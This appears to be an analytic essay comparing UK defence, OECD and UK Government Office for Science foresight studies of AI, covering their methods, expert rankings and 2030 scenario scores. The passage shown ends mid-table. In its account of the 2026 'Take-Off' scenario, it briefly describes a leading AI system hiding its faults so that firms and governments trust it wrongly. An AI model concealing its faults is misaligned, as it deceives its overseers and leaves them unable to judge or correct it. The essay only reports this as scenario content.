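The 22 trends require 462 scores (22 × 21). The UK Ministry of Defence drew the result as a network, with thin lines for medium influence and thick lines for high influence, and left out the weaker links. It does not publish the table of scores or say who filled it in. The chart's key explains line thickness but not the direction of influence, so readers cannot work out incoming and outgoing totals. The accompanying text does not list the links of trend 8.

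Elsewhere, though, the ministry describes several of AI's links in words.

- **Ageing (21)** makes countries more dependent on AI. East Asian states may turn to automation to compensate for older and smaller populations, and armed forces may do the same.
- **Competition for a technological edge (9)** leads states and companies to fight for access to the latest systems and control over them.
- **Inequality (19)** may grow as intelligent machines replace workers.
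- **Extremists and criminals (3)** may find biological weapons easier to obtain, because AI and other advances lower the barriers. The ministry thinks the most sophisticated pathogens will probably remain out of their reach.
- **Trade (12) and demand for resources (14)** change as automation alters where companies make things and what they need to make them.

The first of these is the link between AI and ageing, which ESPAS left out of its own 2024 report. The British team seems to have caught it because of its method, or at least its size. But the descriptions explain how one trend affects another without saying how strongly, and the strength appears only in the chart, which has no explanations. A planner with a limited budget needs both for the same link.

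### Five future worlds, and who makes the rules in them

The ministry's scenarios start from a grid developed for the previous edition. One axis is whether power lies with states or has spread to companies, cities and other groups, and the other is whether those who hold it cooperate or compete. The four resulting types of world are multilateralism, multipolarity, network of actors and fragmentation. The ministry expects reality to be a shifting mixture of these, so for the seventh edition it wrote five "pathways", each leading from the present to a different world order. Minnich (2025), who interviewed two of the ministry's foresight staff, presents the five worlds as new to this edition. The pathways are new, but they build on the earlier grid.

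Each pathway has a short story, some analysis and a list of "watchpoints" (signs that the world may be heading that way). The UK Ministry of Defence does not mention AI in any of them. The closest it comes is indicating who controls technology in general.

| Pathway | What happens | Who controls technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate disasters, a deadly pandemic, organised crime and new weapons push rival powers into working together | States reach a global agreement on regulating technology and sharing knowledge |
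| 2. The current system endures in a multipolar world | A resurgent US and its partners preserve today's institutions and avoid a major war | A US-led coalition takes the initiative on global issues, and the hope of sharing technology attracts other countries |
| 3. Changing spheres of influence | China solves its problems at home and leads a Eurasian bloc while the US retreats | China takes the lead in setting technology standards |
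| 4. Competition and decoupling leads to conflict | Trade wars and contests over resources escalate into a regional war with worldwide effects | No common authority; supply chains split and new weapons spread |
| 5. Incremental instability leads to a new networked order | Many small crises wear states down, and companies, cities and criminal groups fill the gap | A network of companies takes the lead on regulation |

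This is easy to apply to AI. In the first world, governments might agree on common safety rules. In the third, many countries would use AI built to Chinese standards. In the fourth, an agreement to limit AI weapons would be very hard to reach, and in the fifth, the companies that make AI would also regulate it. These differences are reasonable, and a diplomat could use them to test a plan for international rules on AI.

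The speed of AI progress does not vary between the pathways. This is odd, because technological progress is first on the ministry's list of "big questions" about the future. The ministry adds that how people, societies and states adapt may matter more than the technical developments themselves. That may well be right, but the speed of progress determines how long they have to adapt. If AI improves quickly, a law that takes five years to pass might be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

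Leaving AI out creates a more serious problem. The ministry argues elsewhere in the report that if China became the world's technological leader, American diplomatic and military power would probably not be enough to keep the US dominant, either in Asia or globally. If so, a large lead in AI could decide whether the world follows the second pathway or the third. AI would be one of the causes of the world order, but in the scenarios control over technology appears only as a result of it. The ministry could easily have added a watchpoint, such as one country's AI companies pulling several years ahead of everyone else's.

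The ministry returns to AI in a short closing chapter about how governments could rebuild trust. It warns that an unrestricted race to develop AI could create new risks with far-reaching consequences, and suggests that rival powers could build trust by working together on safety. This would have made a good starting point for a sixth pathway. In the first pathway, the powers come together over climate change, disease, crime and weapons, but not over dangerous AI.

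### Future Operating Environments 2040

The Ministry of Defence published *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) on 18 March 2026, 18 months after the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends*. Its purpose is narrower than that of *Global Strategic Trends*, which describes the world in which the armed forces may find themselves, for anyone in government who makes long-term plans. The newer report describes the conditions in which those forces might have to operate, mainly for people who decide on defence policy, the design of the future force and the capabilities it will need. The ministry also intends it for allies, NATO, industry and universities.

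Like the 2024 report, the newer one begins with global drivers, but it adds "disruptors" and actors. Both offer a range of plausible outcomes instead of a single forecast. The Ministry of Defence describes the world the newer report covers as "increasingly complex, competitive and technologically driven", which could also describe the world of the 2024 report. The ministry also links the newer report to the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, for which the older one was meant to serve as evidence.

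The biggest difference is that the horizon is 14 years instead of 31. Nobody can say much about AI in 2055. AI in 2040 is still very uncertain, but the ministry has to think about it now because a warship ordered today may well be in service then, and someone has to decide how large a crew it should carry.

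## How did the OECD's experts choose which AI futures matter?

From August 2023, the OECD asked its Expert Group on AI Futures to rate 131 possible benefits, risks and policies out of ten. The ten of each kind that scored highest for importance became the priorities of its November 2024 report. The ratings indicate what a varied group of specialists wanted governments to work on, but not how likely the benefits or risks are. In a second phase, the OECD moved from ranking to writing scenarios of what AI could be capable of by 2030. It published these in February 2026 and left AI's effects on society largely for later work.

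### The Expert Group on AI Futures

Two OECD teams run the group: the AI Policy Observatory, which studies AI policy for member governments, and the Strategic Foresight Unit in the Secretary-General's office. OECD's *AI Futures*, an overview of the project, lists their earlier events on the subject, going back to a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. OECD (2023) describes a closed workshop where the two teams questioned a few experts from industry and academia about emerging risks from AI. The workshop was part of an initiative on global existential risks, so the teams were considering extreme outcomes early on. The new group had a broader brief that included AI's benefits.

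The group first met on 13 July 2023. According to the OECD (2023), it had 54 members from at least 21 countries, and about a third of the members were women. A year later it had more than 65 members. Its chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. The first meeting included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from Britain, Japan and Israel, and academics and campaigners.

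In its concept note for the group, the OECD planned 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks, but the group met five times in its first year. A 90-minute meeting gives each of 54 people 100 seconds to speak, so the OECD needed another way to collect everyone's views.

### From a brainstorm to 131 items

The OECD's staff compiled a draft list from their own research and earlier events, and the experts commented on it between meetings. The final list had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", mostly policies. In a survey, the experts rated each item from 0 to 10 on two questions.

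- **Importance:** how important is it that governments focus on this item? The OECD told members to weigh both the size of the potential impact and its probability. A 10 meant "the most important issue for governments and the international community".
- **Actionability:** if the political will existed, how much could a group of like-minded countries achieve? The OECD suggested thinking about the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant that governments could do nothing meaningful, and a 10 that they were nearly certain to succeed.

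That makes 262 judgements per person, and some members thought the survey too long for a wider audience.

The staff plotted the items by importance and actionability and divided the chart into quadrants. They labelled items that scored high on both "policy opportunities", important but difficult items "heightened attention needed", and easy items of little importance "nice to haves". They first labelled the remaining quadrant "not worth it" and later changed this to "not high priority". Members asked the OECD to make clear that a low score for actionability means something is hard to do, not that it can wait.

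The staff also calculated the variance of each item's ratings, which measures how much members disagreed. The UK Ministry of Defence published no such measure for its trends.

The OECD does not give the number of survey respondents in its account of the meeting on the first results. The survey went to the group's members, so the number is unlikely to have been much above 54. With so few respondents, a handful of different answers could move an item into or out of the top ten.

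### From 131 items to 30 priorities

By June 2024 the OECD's list had five fewer risks and one fewer policy option, which left 125 items: 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The OECD doesn't explain the change. Its staff may have merged overlapping entries while drafting the report, but that is a guess. The wording of the list affects the result because members rated each item separately. Merging two entries that describe much the same worry gives it one chance of reaching the top ten instead of two.

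The report included the ten benefits, ten risks and ten policies that members rated most important, regardless of how actionable they were. This made it much easier for a benefit to qualify than for a policy, since the report took almost half of the 21 benefits, about a quarter of the 38 risks and only 15% of the 66 policies. Listing ten of each also hides that members rated risks as somewhat more important than benefits overall.

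The OECD published the report on 14 November 2024, 15 months after it began the survey. It had planned two reports, one on risks and benefits and one on solutions. The published report also reviews what governments are doing about the priorities and where gaps remain.

### Ten risks and the trends behind them

The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of the 2024 report, describes all ten risks. The right-hand column below compares them with the long-term trends in the broader foresight reports.

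| Risk | Relation to other long-term trends |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and disinformation | AI weakens democracy and trust in the media |
| Excessive concentration of power | AI gives a few companies and countries more economic and political power |
| Invasive surveillance | AI makes authoritarian rule easier |
| Greater inequality | AI widens the gap between rich and poor, within and between countries |
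| Sophisticated cyberattacks | AI adds to crime and threatens national security |
| Competitive races | Rivalry between companies and countries makes AI less safe |
| Governments unable to keep up | Rapid progress in AI adds to the pressure on governments |
| Incidents in critical systems | Mainly a problem of AI itself, though it grows as societies rely on AI |
| Misaligned objectives | A problem of AI itself |
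| Opacity and unclear accountability | A problem of AI itself, which makes many of the others worse |

So at least half of the ten are effects of AI on something that was already changing. In the case of races, rivalry influences AI instead.

Inequality is on both lists, because the ten benefits include less poverty and inequality. The OECD explains that the effect depends on who gets the gains. It gives low estimates of those gains, between 1% and 7% of global GDP by 2033, and a speculative high one, a tenfold increase over several decades if AI reaches human level in every area. Democracy is also on both lists, since AI could help citizens hold institutions to account.

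Climate change appears only as a problem that AI could help to solve. The ten risks do not include AI's electricity use or mass unemployment, although one of the ten policies is to prepare workers for disruption, and the OECD adds that policymakers could think more about AI displacing labour on a large scale. Population ageing is on neither list.

The other policies include clearer liability rules, bans on certain uses ("red lines"), disclosure of how developers build and test their models, risk management, and more safety research. The OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter in a report on the digital economy, lists liability rules, red lines, and controls on training and deploying high-risk systems among the measures that members agreed were most important. A moratorium on advanced AI had less support.

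The members' agreement on policies is arguably more useful than their ranking of risks. They disagreed deeply about how powerful AI would become, but someone who expects superhuman AI in five years and someone who thinks it is a fantasy can both want a company to pay for the harm its system causes. A government can therefore adopt such a rule without deciding who is right.

### Good futures, bad futures and disagreement

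The OECD also used the survey to build scenarios. Its staff took the top 20% of items for importance, kept those in the top half for actionability, and drew from them six features of desirable futures and six of undesirable ones. In the desirable futures, for instance, countries cooperate on safe AI and many people share the benefits, while in the undesirable ones competition drives a race to the bottom and a few people capture the gains. The plan for the November 2023 meeting was to explore which policies would lead towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

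This approach has two problems. Some of the desirable features are already policies, such as "controlled training and deployment of high-risk models and applications", so asking which policies would bring them about is partly circular. The filter for actionability also removes any danger that members considered grave but hard to influence, though governments may need to rehearse their responses to such dangers. The scenarios still had some use inside the OECD, which says they were a key input to a meeting of its Global Strategy Group on how to govern AI worldwide.

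At the first meeting, members agreed not to force a consensus, and the summaries of later meetings record disputes. Some members saw open-source AI as a counterweight to companies that keep their models closed, while others feared it would be misused. One member thought comparing AI with nuclear weapons was misleading because the harm from AI is invisible, but others replied that radiation is invisible too.

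The largest dispute was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. The concept note had claimed a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for it. In June 2024 several members wanted a separate workstream and asked what would happen if AGI arrived by 2027. Others objected that AGI already got too much attention, and that large technology companies encouraged this attention to attract funding. One proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically but weaknesses such as inventing facts remain.

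The meetings took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. This probably made people speak more frankly. It also means outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, the members who worked for AI companies all took the same side.

### What a ranking by experts can and cannot show

#### Who did the rating

The concept note describes no procedure for choosing members. Several people at the first meeting came from organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who have spent a decade on a danger tend to consider it important. But the group was not one-sided, because it also included the AI Now Institute and the digital-rights organisation Access Now, which focus more on present harms. The geographical gap is more serious. No listed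 participant had an affiliation in China, Africa or Latin America, and one point raised at that meeting was that developing countries might have to follow rules made by others.

Some members noticed a further bias in the first results. They argued that people favour what they already know, so items about "AI safety" may have scored higher because people can grasp the concept. This bias seems hard to avoid in a survey, since respondents can't rate a danger that nobody has thought of.

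#### Importance without a separate probability

The OECD told members to take probability into account, but members gave only a single score for importance. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing a million people and another has a 50% chance of killing 20,000. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 for both, so a careful member might give them the same score, but a government should treat them differently. It can budget for the second as a likely event, while the first calls for prevention and for emergency plans that it will probably never use.

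Members could also interpret the scale differently. A 10 meant the single most important issue, so a member who took that literally could give only one, while a member who read it more loosely might give a dozen.

The OECD was aware of the gap. In June 2024 it was preparing a forecasting exercise with the company Hypermind, in which experts would estimate how likely the benefits and risks that the group had identified were. It planned to compare their answers with those of "superforecasters", people who have a good record of predicting events but do not necessarily know much about AI. It described the exercise as an experiment.

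#### Averages and extremes

A ranking by importance favours items that everyone finds fairly important over those that divide the group. Some members rated loss of control among the most important risks and others rated it among the least, which would average out to a middling score. The list of ten does not include loss of control under its own name, but it does include misaligned objectives.

Members proposed several remedies. One was to repeat the survey to see whether opinions had changed, as in the Delphi method, where experts see the group's answers and can revise their own over several rounds. Another was to debate each disagreement until both sides accepted a description of it as fair. The OECD said it would consider repeating the survey and promised to show members its drafts so they could check how it described their disagreements.

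In separate work on measuring AI, the OECD says that expert judgement should involve the right experts, a well-framed task, an established process and, ideally, a consensus. The 2023 survey would not fully meet that standard. But it would be unfair to fault the group for a lack of consensus, because the question of what governments should care about has no correct answer, unlike the question of what a machine can do now.

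#### What the member states accept

Formal OECD reports on AI go through political as well as expert review. Government delegates in the OECD's working party on AI were due to review the report before publication. The group's chairs later suggested reserving formal publications for subjects on which OECD members agree, and using blog posts and working papers for more exploratory ideas.

The OECD's remit also affected the choice. When a member asked for more attention to national security, the staff replied that defence lies outside that remit, which limits what they can recommend. Each organisation looks for what it can act on, which is one reason not to compare the OECD's ten risks directly with the UK Ministry of Defence's trends.

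### Four scenarios for AI in 2030

The group planned its second phase at its November 2024 meeting, held on the day the OECD published its report. Members agreed that the group was best at foresight methods such as scenarios, and they chose two projects. One would explore what AI might become able to do, and the other would build on the first to explore the effects on particular sectors, such as health care, education or energy. One member argued that the group needed to understand the technology before its effects. In March 2025 the OECD (2025) put a "deep dive" on AI capabilities on the group's agenda.

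Hobbs and colleagues delivered the first project in February 2026. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, projected existing trends, and revised their scenarios after comments from the Expert Group. Eight of the specialists worked at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. None worked for an AI company, so the project avoided sales pitches but also missed people who know what the companies have not yet released. Because the result is a working paper, it could go further than a formal report and include a variant with superintelligence.

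The four scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress. The third column of the table gives the length of software tasks that AI could complete in more than half of attempts by mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would need.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Software tasks | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Roughly what it could do in 2025, with detailed prompts and checking by people | 4 hours | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
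| Progress slows | Useful assistance with well-defined tasks; people still review important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many month-long professional tasks on a computer; people set the goals and limits | 24 days | Moore's law, the doubling of chips' computing power about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all cognitive tasks at or above human level, in pursuit of broad goals | More than a month | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell at an increasing rate |

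These task lengths come from extrapolating a trend. In 2025 the best systems could handle software tasks about two hours long, and that length had been doubling every seven months. For "progress stalls", Hobbs and colleagues allow one more doubling. For "progress continues", they keep the pace constant, which gives about eight doublings by mid-2030 and a length of more than 500 hours. If each doubling instead takes 30% longer than the one before, there is time for fewer than five, and the length reaches only about 50 hours, roughly a tenth as long.

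The calculation also suggests that the paper's "days" are 24 hours long, since 24 of them make 576 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than three months for such a task, though the scenario's description says a month. Officials who read the figure as 24 working days would underestimate how capable AI is in this scenario.

#### The evidence for and against

For each scenario, Hobbs and colleagues list reasons to believe it and reasons to doubt it. They argue for continued progress mainly on the grounds that the inputs can keep growing. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. One estimate is that this could continue until 2030, when companies could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Around then, the supply of electricity would begin to slow growth. Algorithms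 have also improved, and the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

More computing power does not guarantee more ability, however. Each new generation of OpenAI's models has used about a hundred times as much computing power as the last, so even a small drop in the return on it would put off investors. Since 2024 companies have also trained models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers. This works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and may not carry over to messier problems. AI systems also do not keep learning on the job as people do.

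Acceleration depends above all on whether AI can speed up AI research, and the evidence on this conflicted. In a trial at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed tasks 26% faster. In another trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by about 20%, although the developers believed they had worked faster. Hobbs and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their evidence ends in October 2025, and AI has since moved well past the plateau in their first scenario.

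Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four scenarios, but they asked the nine specialists what they expected. The answers matched "progress slows" and "progress continues", although every specialist thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. This is about as close as the paper comes to a central estimate, and a minister who can prepare for only two scenarios could reasonably start with those.

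### Scoring the scenarios with the AI Capability Indicators

The OECD's nine AI Capability Indicators compare AI with people on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed and reviewed the indicators. Hobbs and colleagues use them to describe each scenario.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
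| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition means monitoring one's own reasoning, for instance noticing that a plan has gone wrong. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in a natural environment.

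The indicators are useful because they break AI progress into parts that matter to different ministries. A transport ministry can look at vision and robotics, and an education ministry at language and social interaction. In all the main scenarios, physical skills lag behind mental ones, which suggests that office work will change before nursing or plumbing.

Each scenario also has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or more slowly than others. In "forgetful AI", a variant of "progress continues", systems become creative and good at checking their own work but remain poor at learning and memory. Their scores for social interaction and problem solving also fall by a point, because it is hard to deal with people without remembering them. Such variants resemble the "mediocre futures" that a member of the group suggested in 2024.

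The five-level scale is coarse, though. AI gets the same scores for language and social interaction whether progress slows or continues, even though the length of the software tasks differs by a factor of 12. The baseline was also out of date. It reflects AI in late 2024, and Hobbs and colleagues reuse it unchanged for a world in which progress stops after 2025, so the scores don't reflect a year of rapid improvement.

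### The social trends the scenarios leave out

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* combines five critical uncertainties. Hobbs and colleagues essentially vary one, the progress of the technology. They discuss regulation, the economy, public opinion and geopolitics in a short passage on what might speed AI up or slow it down. For example, a lack of productivity gains could discourage investors, and rivalry between countries could cut off access to chips or prompt large national investments. Local opposition can matter too. A data-centre project in Chile had to pause until its developer dealt with concerns about water.

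In all these cases society influences AI. Hobbs and colleagues do not examine how AI affects jobs, inequality, democracy or public finances. For "progress accelerates" they describe machines that can perform almost all professional tasks on a computer, but not what happens to the people who used to do that work. In their defence, the group had planned to study capabilities first and the effects on particular sectors afterwards, and a single paper might have covered both badly.

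The 2024 report has the opposite gap, listing many effects of AI on society without connecting them to a particular level of capability. Its experts worried about inequality, for instance, but AI that can do two days of a programmer's work will affect wages very differently from AI that can do three months of it. A finance ministry that wants to know what "progress continues" would mean for tax revenue in 2030 will have to work out the connection itself, because one document describes the AI's abilities and the other raises the concern about inequality.

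## How does the UK government build its AI 2030 scenarios?

The UK's Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, using morphological analysis to narrow 32 combinations to five. In June 2026 it revised the set and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The new scenarios connect AI's abilities to jobs, growth and tax revenue, a step the OECD left for later work. These connections are plausible but rest on judgement. The set also omits some important combinations, such as the fastest progress with good security.

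### Five uncertainties and 32 combinations

The office worked quickly to have the first set ready for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023, and warned that it might have missed some evidence. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government took part in workshops and peer review.

The Government Office for Science built its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) from 27 smaller uncertainties, such as how well AI would understand the physical world and whether the supply of chips would hold up. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It separately listed changes it considered fairly certain, such as the leading models continuing to improve for a few years, and these form the background to every scenario.

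The team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty. For access, one extreme is that large technology companies own most AI systems and control who can use them. The other is that start-ups and open-source developers compete with these companies, and people can run capable models themselves. The team admits that two outcomes are unrealistically few, but using only two keeps the number of combinations manageable. Two outcomes for each of the five uncertainties give 32 combinations, while five outcomes for each would have given 3,125.

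### How consistency tests shorten the list

The team used morphological analysis to narrow down the 32 possible futures without writing a story for each. They took the outcomes two at a time and asked whether both could plausibly occur together. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there were 40 combinations to check. Rejecting one combination removes eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can still turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways.

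The office reports which outcomes the experts thought fitted together best, but not which pairs it rejected. The experts associated high capability with controlled access, because the best models need so much data and computing power. They also associated it with poor safety, because safety measures lag behind. They associated both good safety and wide use with cooperation between countries. The table shows what would have happened if the team had turned these four opinions into strict rules.

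| Hypothetical rule | Futures left |
|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| No high capability with open access | 24 |
| No high capability with good safety | 20 |
| No good safety with low cooperation | 16 |
| No wide use with low cooperation | 13 |

The second rule covers eight futures but removes only four, because the first rule has already removed the others. The four rules leave 13 futures, which happens to match the number on the office's real shortlist. But the office cannot have used these rules, because three of its five final scenarios break at least one of them. It must have treated the experts' opinions as tendencies and rejected only the futures it found much harder to believe.

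The experts then voted on the 13 futures to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. Likelihood was not a criterion, so a future may have been dropped only because it resembled another. The team also moved away from the extremes when writing the final stories, so some of the scores below are intermediate. The Government Office for Science scored the five scenarios as follows, where 5 means the most capable, open, safe, widely used or cooperative.

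| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | In brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Powerful open-source systems cause accidents and help attackers |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Firms automate jobs with reliable, specialised AI, and the public objects |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Many moderately capable systems bring new businesses and a wave of fraud |
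| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A company launches what seems to be human-level AI, which nobody can fully test |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Progress is slow and investors lose interest |

Morphological analysis narrowed the choice of themes, and the team used its judgement to make the final selection. A different team could start from the same 32 combinations and choose a different five. The Centre for Future Generations, which also combined morphological analysis with expert panels, says it does not present its approach as universally replicable.

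The office also wrote ten "wildcards", radical events that it considered possible but unlikely by 2030. They include an AI that exceeds all people at all mental tasks, and a security breach that lets anyone use the leading company's models. Departments can use the wildcards to test their plans against shocks.

### What 32 members of the public thought

The office and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, also commissioned the research company Thinks to study how the public felt about the five futures.

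Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops. At the first, held in person, they discussed how much safety, capability, use and constraints (such as regulation) should matter for the UK. They went through the five scenarios and then revisited their priorities. At the second, held online, they reviewed the main risks and opportunities and discussed who should act on them.

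Participants agreed that safety came first. They valued constraints mainly as a way to make AI safer, and they were more comfortable with less capable AI than with less safe AI. They preferred AI Disappoints, the scenario in which the technology changes least. They thought its main risk was wasted money, which some were content to accept.

They considered the "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scenario inevitable, along with the public backlash. They were confused about how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. The office had listed economic growth and higher tax revenue among that scenario's opportunities, but it expects the opposite in the most similar scenario of the 2026 set.

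Participants thought government and regulators were mainly responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs. They wanted the state to discourage mass redundancies and use taxes to help pay for retraining. They also expected older people to find it harder to learn new skills, a concern that the scenarios hardly develop.

The study had 32 participants, too few to represent the country, and the office says a much larger exercise is necessary. The office also wrote the scenarios to be difficult, so it isn't surprising that people chose the mildest. But this can't fully explain their choice, because they expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario. The priorities they discussed did not include global cooperation, so the study is a poor guide to how people would weigh safety against falling behind other countries.

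### The June 2026 update

The Government Office for Science published the new scenarios on 15 June 2026. AI had changed a great deal since 2023. By the office's figures, leading models in March 2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and by February 2026 they succeeded about as often on tasks that take 12 hours. China had also become the leader in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

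The team kept most of the old structure. Its main change was to separate labour displacement from adoption, because a country can use a lot of AI without losing many jobs. The six uncertainties are now capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Security covers whether AI behaves as intended and how much harm people do with it.

Officials from 13 departments and agencies contributed to the workshops, and the office thanks 16 outside experts for advice or peer review, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. Two of the 16 also worked on the OECD's project, Hamish Hobbs as lead author of its scenarios and Francesca Rossi as co-chair of its expert group. Agreement between the British and OECD scenarios is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups were entirely separate.

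Six uncertainties, each with two extremes, would give 64 combinations. The Government Office for Science says it used the same methodology as in 2023 but describes no new round of elimination or voting. It rewrote the evidence and the stories, kept many of the themes, and added one largely new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
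|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good. A 5 for security is welcome, but a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers, and a 5 for access means that AI helps both small businesses and criminals. The office draws the scores as radar charts, so a larger shape can easily look like a better future.

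The scores are also relative to what the office thinks is plausible by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and even a 1 for adoption means widespread use.

The figures in the table come from the headings of the scenario narratives. In Annex C, which covers changes since the first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3. The 3 better fits the narrative, in which open models have narrowed the gap with closed ones and competition keeps AI affordable. The discrepancy is small, and the scores are rough judgements.

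#### Three speeds of progress

The office uses only three values for capability. At 1, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. At 3, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can do work that takes an experienced person a month or longer. At 5, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, partly because it speeds up its own development.

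The middle value looks cautious for a world in which progress continues. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, 14 times the 12 hours reached in February 2026, so AI would need nearly four more doublings in task length. If task length doubles every seven months, the rate cited by both the office and Hobbs and colleagues, AI would reach month-long software tasks in spring 2028. But task length rose from four minutes to 12 hours in 23 months, doubling about every three months, and at that rate AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2027.

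The office warns against simple extrapolation. Software is easier to check than most work, and most employers need AI to succeed more than half the time. The phrase "or longer" also allows for tasks that take more than a month. Still, a department preparing for continued progress should not assume that AI will be limited to month-long tasks in 2030.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same AI capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which helps readers see how much depends on factors other than capability. The last two scenarios differ mainly in whether people stay involved in most tasks. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms use AI to automate many jobs.

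### How the uncertainties affect one another

In an annex, the office describes how each of the six uncertainties relates to the others. These are the main links.

| When this rises | This tends to happen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Access narrows | Few companies can afford the data and computing power |
| Capability | Security falls | Safety measures lag behind new abilities |
| Capability | Cooperation falls | Countries race one another |
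| Access | Security falls | Users can remove the safeguards from open models |
| Security | Adoption rises | People and firms trust the systems more |
| Security | Displacement rises | Firms give trusted systems more autonomy and less supervision |
| Adoption | Displacement rises | AI cannot replace many workers unless many firms use it |
| Cooperation | Security rises | Countries can agree on common standards |

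The Government Office for Science explains the links it draws, such as why capability tends to reduce security, but does not give their strength. The Ministry of Defence charted the strength of its links without giving reasons for them.

The office also notes that some links can have opposite effects. Poor security could push countries apart or frighten them into cooperating. The Augmented Growth scenario depends on the second effect, with dangerous incidents leading allies to agree on safety standards.

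The least obvious link is that better security could displace more workers. A hospital, for instance, would not let AI manage its waiting lists alone until it trusted the system, and the clerks would keep their jobs until then.

But the scores do not follow mechanically from such links. Take-Off has the worst security and the most displacement. In this scenario, an arms race and commercial pressure drive adoption, and the leading system hides its faults, so firms and governments rely on AI they should not trust. The combination is coherent, but the explanation comes from the story rather than the table of links.

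### From adoption to tax revenue

Transformation Economy contains the longest chain of economic effects, which starts when firms adopt AI. An AI worker costs much less than a person, so these firms gain an advantage, and their rivals accept legal risks to catch up.

In one scenario, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely from 2029 onwards. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often for lower pay, and unemployment rises to recession levels.

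People without wages spend less, and the office expects this weak consumer demand to cancel nearly all the growth that advanced AI would otherwise bring. The government also collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

Profits might have made up for some of the lost tax, but much of the money goes abroad. Two American companies supply the leading AI systems. Expensive energy and planning constraints limit British data centres, so the UK also increasingly relies on cloud computing in the rest of Europe.

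Suppose 100 accountants earn £40,000 each and AI replaces all of them. Only fifty find new work, which pays a fifth less. The group's combined pay falls from £4 million to £1.6 million, or by 60%. Their income tax falls by even more, because people on lower pay owe a smaller share of their income in tax. The accountants' old employer saves money, but some of the saving goes to the American company that supplies the AI.

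#### How firm is the chain?

The link from displacement to weak demand is the most debatable, and the office cites research on both sides. If AI makes services cheaper, people may buy more of them, and firms may then need more workers. But people may buy less if unemployment rises and wages fall first. According to the office, the outcome depends on the size of the productivity gains, how income is distributed and what the government does.

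The office's economic assumptions for all five scenarios show how much turns on this.

| Scenario | Speed and extent of adoption | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
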